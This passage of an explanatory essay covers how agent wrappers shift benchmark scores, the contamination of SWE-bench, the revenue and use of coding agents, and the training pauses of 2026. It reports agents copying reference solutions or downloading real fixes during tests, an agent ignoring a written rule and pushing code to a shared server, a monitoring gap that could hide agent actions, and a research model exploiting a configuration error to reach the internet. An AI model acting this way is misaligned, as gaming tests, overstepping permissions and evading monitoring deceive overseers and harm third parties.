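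The survey also compares wrappers around the same or similar models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench tasks depending on its wrapper, a spread of 20 points. A year or so later, Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, a spread of about four points, part of which must come from mixing two models.

METR tested the same idea on its time-horizon tasks because people kept asking whether its plain wrappers led it to underrate models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those wrappers with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. Besides ReAct, METR used its own wrapper, Triframe, in which some copies of the model propose actions, others rate them, and the software carries out only the highest-rated action.

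To judge the differences, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamplings of its data. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamplings, nearly an even split. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR had worried that Claude Code needed more tokens, but quadrupling its token allowance barely changed the result.

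The comparison is a little unfair to the commercial products, which are designed for a person to check in occasionally. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted, but there was no user to reply. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had tuned for Codex. METR thought the tuned version might do better, but doubted it would double the time horizon.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added a control that most comparisons lack. Because an agent can pass a task one day and fail it the next, they tested whether changing the wrapper alters more results than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source product. On the 45 hardest tasks they used from SWE-bench Verified, a new wrapper changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the typical comparison, the same share as a second run with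 nothing changed.

Changing the model made far more difference than changing the wrapper. In mini-SWE-agent, the weakest of the seven models solved 13 and 15 of the 45 tasks in two runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37. Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code and 38 in OpenCode. It had room to score higher, so its similar scores across the three wrappers are not just a ceiling effect.

Some pairings of model and wrapper did matter. OpenCode lowered one Qwen model's score by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of tasks, apparently because it did not let the model continue replies that had hit a length limit. But on the 45 hard tasks, a DeepSeek model scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent. A poor connection between a wrapper and a test can lower scores much more. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one wrapper scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4%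 with a full one.

Wrappers still affect the cost of running an agent. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that wrappers around the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, but by up to fortyfold in tokens per solved task.

### What happened to SWE-bench

Much of this evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, which is now outdated. Vals AI has archived its results for the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed". Dan and colleagues say it can no longer measure the best models because those models solved almost every problem, and because it was hard to rule out that they had seen the older problems and fixes in training.

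If the models had seen the answers in training, some of the gain that looks like skill is memory. An agent with web access can also look up the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, before they cut off network access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

The intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro, had similar trouble. One leading model copied the reference solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of those after testers blocked GitHub. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, blocked the network and graded every change on a fresh copy of the computer. Even so, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired set in Claude Code, and Kimi K3 solved 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent. Because the network was blocked, copying during the test can't explain these scores, though the models may still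 have remembered solutions.

Epoch AI's own results are a reason not to dismiss wrappers. In February 2026 it upgraded its wrapper, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and the main models scored significantly higher when retested. Because it changed all three at once, nobody can tell how much the wrapper contributed.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The largest recent effect of a wrapper was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and it scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports Astra's results in two wrappers.

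ARC Prize's standard wrapper is the same for every company's models and lets a model select notes to carry forward. The other wrapper, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own system for managing context. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long conversations instead of letting them overflow.

| Reasoning setting | Standard wrapper | Provider Adapter |
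|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores in the two columns, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the gap is at least 36 points. Runs in the Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting.

OpenAI had explained a similar gap two months earlier, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard wrapper deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and some short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the wrapper also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead of cutting it, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

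OpenAI benefits from higher scores and sells the service that has these settings, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the main point. They also suggest that retained reasoning explains only part of the gain, because the Provider Adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points with the reasoning setting at "none", when there should be little hidden reasoning to keep. The fuller record of the game probably helped as well.

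These wrappers handle memory differently. OpenAI's method resembles the pruned summary in Gao's design, but the model's developer now supplies it as part of the service, and the customer can't read the reasoning it preserves. This makes it harder to tell which parts of the system belong to the model and which to the wrapper.

ARC Prize defends its standard wrapper because it treats every company's model alike, and because a future AGI ought to manage with it. That is reasonable for ranking models, but scores from the other wrapper better show what a customer's agent can do. Comparing a score from one wrapper with a score from the other is a mistake for either purpose. The technology site TNW reported in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many outlets, including TNW itself, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard wrapper. Astra scored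 62.7% in that wrapper, so the new model accounts for about 55 points of the difference and the change of wrapper for about 37.

### Stopgap or lasting part

On one reading, wrappers were a stopgap that programmers wrote in 2023 and 2024 to make up for what models did badly, until training taught the models to do those things themselves. This fits the emphasis on reinforcement learning in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The disappearance of SWE-agent's special commands also supports this reading, as does METR's failure to find any advantage in elaborate commercial wrappers. Models now write some of their own tools. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then a program to model the guards' patrols and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

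A competing interpretation is that the loop, memory and tools were always indispensable, and training only made models use them well. Raschka writes in *Components of A Coding Agent* that in many applications, tools, context management and memory matter as much as the model. He adds that the same model can seem much more capable in Claude Code or Codex than in a plain chat window. Astra's solvers would have been useless without a computer to run them on, and mini-SWE-agent, though short, still has a loop, a record and a shell.

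The two readings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different parts of the wrapper. The evidence that the wrapper is a stopgap concerns extra machinery, such as special editors and panels of model copies that vote on each action, while the evidence that it is a lasting part concerns the basic equipment Gao listed in 2020. Together, the comparisons suggest that an agent needs an adequate wrapper but gains little from a better one, at least for programming. ARC Prize's standard wrapper was apparently inadequate for a model that had learned to rely on a fuller memory. On this view, the forecasters correctly identified what a predictor lacked, but better models have brought most of the progress since 2024.

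To help settle what remains uncertain, researchers could repeat the 2024 comparison with a current model, giving it the relevant files and allowing a single reply. A high score would mean that training had made even the loop unnecessary for such tasks. Researchers could also test memory this way, on work that lasts for weeks. If models managed with a plain record or their own brief notes, as ARC Prize hopes, then memory, the part of the wrapper that now matters most, would also look like a stopgap.

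Moving trained models between wrappers would also help separate the effects of training from those of the wrapper. A model that has learned to act in general should do about as well in an unfamiliar wrapper, while one that has learned the conventions of a particular wrapper should do worse. The evidence so far is mixed. Liu and Han found little difference for most of their models, but they cite work in which models fine-tuned on records from one wrapper lost up to 29 points in another. mini-SWE-agent's developers recommend it for training models, partly because it helps avoid this kind of overfitting.

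The most direct test of the original forecast would be to run a large model in mini-SWE-agent after next-token training but before any reinforcement learning, and compare its score with the finished version's. If the two scored about the same, the wrapper would account for most of the change from predictor to agent. The smaller PaLM models in the ReAct experiments did badly until they were trained on successful examples, which suggests that the gap would be large. But even without further training, a 2026 model would have an advantage over GPT-3, because the web pages it learned from probably include many records of agents at work.

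## Whether agents paid, and whether restraint held

By 2026, agents could do enough programming that customers could choose between software that advises and software that acts. AI companies had bet that customers would pay for software that acts. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this bet as Gwern did, by saying that users want agents and investors are excited about them. It quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Customers have since spent billions of dollars on agents, but it is much less clear that companies' output has changed.

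### Revenue from coding agents

AI companies rarely report agent revenue separately from chatbot revenue. The clearest exception is Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Citing the company's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reported in February that Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year. That was about 18% of Anthropic's total of $14 billion.

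A run rate projects recent sales over a full year. A Reuters column that Willison (2026) recorded, citing a person familiar with the matter, gives Anthropic's method as

run rate = 13 × U + 12 × M,

where U is the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use and M is a month of subscriptions. A run rate of $2.5 billion therefore means that Claude Code was earning roughly $200 million a month, and it says nothing about whether customers would keep paying.

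Anthropic's customers kept paying. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) puts the company's revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and, according to media reports, $16.8 billion in the third. These totals include chat, so they don't show how much of the growth came from agents. Agents probably account for much of it, because most of the money comes from customers who pay by use, and an agent calls the model many times per task.

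Anthropic filed a prospectus in October before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from more than 950 a year earlier. However, five customers supplied about a quarter of the revenue. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), these probably include rival laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers, and such buyers want training data more than an agent's work.

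Whether agents are profitable for the companies that sell them is less certain. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, but it has also promised to spend about $900 billion over the long term, mostly on computing. Understanding AI calculates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover such commitments. It also raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation, since growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz instead attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and thinks growth was likely to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

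### Wider use without wider profits

Large companies are also using agents more widely. *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, or moving them beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026) reports that 1,719 people answered the online survey in May and June and that 36% of them worked for companies of that size, so the 40% figure is based on about 620 responses. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four points, so the rise is probably real. But the respondents were not a random sample, and each was judging their own employer.

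Companies often use agents in only a few departments. Among respondents from companies of all sizes, 12% reported scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. A company can evidently count as scaling agents even if most of its departments are not doing so.

McKinsey also asked whether AI had affected earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), a common measure of profit, and only 37% reported any effect. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* (2026) describes this share as unchanged from the year before, although last year's report, by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025), gave 39%. Either way, the share did not rise while agents spread. Yet eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity.

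The flat share is weak evidence against agents in particular, because the question covers AI of every kind. It also counts companies without measuring how much each gained, so total profits from AI could have grown a lot while the share stayed at 37%. Cost may explain part of the gap. If a company's employees save time but its bill for model use rises by as much as that time is worth, Anthropic's revenue will grow and the company's earnings will not. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

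### Much more code, slightly more software

The best evidence on whether agents are more useful than tools that only advise comes from software developers, many of whom used a tool before they used agents. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026 through three generations of AI. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, and the developer decides whether to keep it, so it is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Synchronous agents, such as Claude Code running on the developer's computer, write and edit code alongside the developer. Asynchronous agents work on a task separately and return the finished changes.

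They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Comparing developers from the same year would have been misleading because many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. They then measured several stages of the work, including commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests (requests for other developers to review changes and merge them into the project), and releases (numbered versions of the finished program). The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three generations.

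| Measure | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%. With agents added, the increases were 180% and 30%. Agents therefore helped beyond what autocomplete had done, but they added only about 20 percentage points to the increase in releases.

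Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work at each later stage. A developer can receive ten times as much code, but somebody still has to review it, decide whether it belongs in the program and prepare the release. They describe this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, and estimate it at 0.25, meaning that extra AI output is a poor substitute for human effort. If code and review matter equally at some stage, output there is

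Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the amount of code, H is the amount of human review, and both start at 1. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises it by 26%, and an unlimited supply of code would add almost nothing more. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the ceiling resembles the one that Amdahl's law puts on a process with a human reviewer. Gwern treated that ceiling as a reason to remove the reviewer. In these data most developers had apparently not done so, or had found other human work that they couldn't remove.

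A 30% increase in releases would still be valuable if people used the software. Demirer and colleagues checked the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and the download site SourceForge. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data can't show which.

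The study does not cover software that companies build for their own use, where agents could save the most money. It is also observational, although it included similar tests on coding tools without AI to check for false effects. The Mack Institute at Wharton and the Chicago AI Incubator helped fund it. Part of the data came from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the coding assistants in the study.

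### Agents as freelancers

A company that sells an agent wants it to finish jobs that customers would otherwise pay people to do. The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can do this, using 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours per project. An agent attempts the whole project and succeeds if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

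When Diamond, Yue and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Eight months later, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) later gave the top score as 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects, up from 6 at the start. The newer models also ran in better wrappers, as Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* acknowledges, so the gain isn't due to the models alone.

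An agent that fails five times in six can still be worth trying. The projects had cost $144,000, or $600 each on average. Suppose a client tries the agent first and hires a freelancer only if the result is not good enough. On an average project with a 15.8% chance of success, the client expects to save

0.158 × $600 ≈ $95,

from which she must subtract the cost of running the agent and judging its work. At the original 2.5%, the expected saving was $15. A client who can see at a glance whether an animation is acceptable may come out ahead. One who has to pay an engineer for two hours to check a building plan probably won't.

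The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of risks from AI, built the index with Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect agents that score higher on the index to be more useful in practice, but point out that its projects are well defined and mostly self-contained. Even a very high score would not mean that agents could replace a freelancer, who also has to find out what a vague client wants. When Yanakiev (2026) checked the public leaderboard in early September for *Can AI agents replace freelancers*, the top score was still 15.8%.

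### Where people still intervene

People can control an agent by approving each action, stepping in when it goes wrong or inspecting the finished work. In programming, much of the human effort has moved towards inspection. An asynchronous agent writes an entire pull request without supervision, but a person normally reviews it before it enters the program. Here again Karnofsky's second step is separable, because a person still decides whether the work takes effect, even though the agent has already acted many times.

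Agents still often need people to step in on longer tasks. In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI estimated that people had intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a skilled person four to eight hours. The estimate was for OpenAI's own researchers, who know how to correct an agent. Less experienced users might have to intervene more often, or might not notice when they should.

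An agent that needs such interventions can still be a good investment. If a person spends 30 minutes rescuing a task that would have taken her six hours, the agent has saved more than nine-tenths of her time. But she has to be available and recognise that something is wrong. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, found that adding a human expert increased agents' completion rates by up to 70%, as Yanakiev reports. Upwork earns money when clients hire people, and 70% was its best case, but the finding fits the 2023 reports that people's small corrections had contributed more than anyone noticed.

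Anthropic's engineers seem to have moved furthest from checking everything themselves. According to Mint, the prospectus states that Claude wrote 90% of contributions to the company's code in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Reviewing all of this code at the old pace would have taken people 45 times as long, so either they read most of it much faster or software did much of the checking.

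This affects whether human review is worth keeping, which depends on whether the loss it prevents exceeds its cost. Agents give reviewers much more to look at, so each hour of their attention is harder to spare. Companies therefore have a reason to rely more on automatic checks. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer describes running coding agents every day with a file of written rules. One agent ignored a rule in capital letters and twice sent code to a shared server. He concluded that agents may ignore written rules, so software has to enforce the important ones.

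A company that replaces approval with automatic monitoring depends on the monitoring to cover every action, but it can have gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several flaws in OpenAI's internal safeguards during a pilot review. Agents could have used one of them, which OpenAI had missed, to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

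Mistakes in 2026 also affected people who had never bought an agent. During a broad review that followed an incident in July, OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The first risk listed in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended ways, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed." A company that counts only its own losses when deciding how much to review will overlook such harm to strangers.

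### The pauses of 2026

In 2021, OpenAI could still argue that WebGPT was too weak to do serious harm. By late 2026, Anthropic was selling more agents than ever and telling investors that harmful actions had already happened. The risk warning and the revenue figures appeared in the same prospectus, which is strong evidence that leading companies would build agents from their best models despite seeing the danger.

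It doesn't follow that competition always defeats caution, because both companies also held something back that year.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its Mythos model | February to June |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Part of September |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

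OpenAI paused training after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company blocked that access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026; "Two AI giants call for slower AI development on the same day") reports OpenAI's later statement that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI still released new products. In early November, Yicai also reported the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, which the company rates "Critical", the top level of its own scale of cybersecurity risk.

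Anthropic's delay became widely known on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had begun making the case for such a step in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledged that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom" and argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

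Anthropic made some real changes along with the delay. Yicai reports that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, though work on alignment and security is exempt.

### How much the companies gave up

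The case for taking this restraint seriously is that a company in a pure race would not give up part of its lead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches is scathing about the announcement, but it accepts that Anthropic moved the training date, because the prospectus had already disclosed the delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

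Tech Trenches' main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because only the company knew the original start date and it will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough. Meanwhile Anthropic kept releasing products, with new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, which suggests that investors were not very worried about the delay. The rise doesn't show that they liked it, because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy.

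The delay was also partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued at Anthropic and would make up some of the lost time. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months, six weeks is roughly a third of a doubling, a gap customers would hardly notice.

The 14-day rule better shows how much competition limits a company acting alone. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. His own company, Anthropic, will wait 14. He presumably thinks the longer period is safer, and the most natural explanation for the difference is that Anthropic doesn't want to wait that long unless its rivals do too. Mowshowitz found the same attitude in the prospectus. In his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the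 company but will not pace development more generally unless the whole industry does. It also expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to help build better AI.

Other critics wanted much more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called the essay a step in the right direction. But he argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating a slowdown with China. He thinks very low risk would require many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. This is again the competitive argument, applied to countries instead of companies.

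Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices for safety and sometimes does not. The record of 2026 supports this. The companies were willing to delay training, which affects future products, and sometimes to hold back a new model, but they were not as willing to withdraw agents that customers were already paying for. This is roughly what one would expect if caution can slow a company down but rarely makes it give up existing revenue.

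OpenAI responded to Amodei's essay the same day by proposing an adjustable limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Neither this limit nor Amodei's waiting period was law at the start of December. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. An extension would be a harder test of restraint than the original six weeks, especially if a competitor released a stronger model in the meantime.
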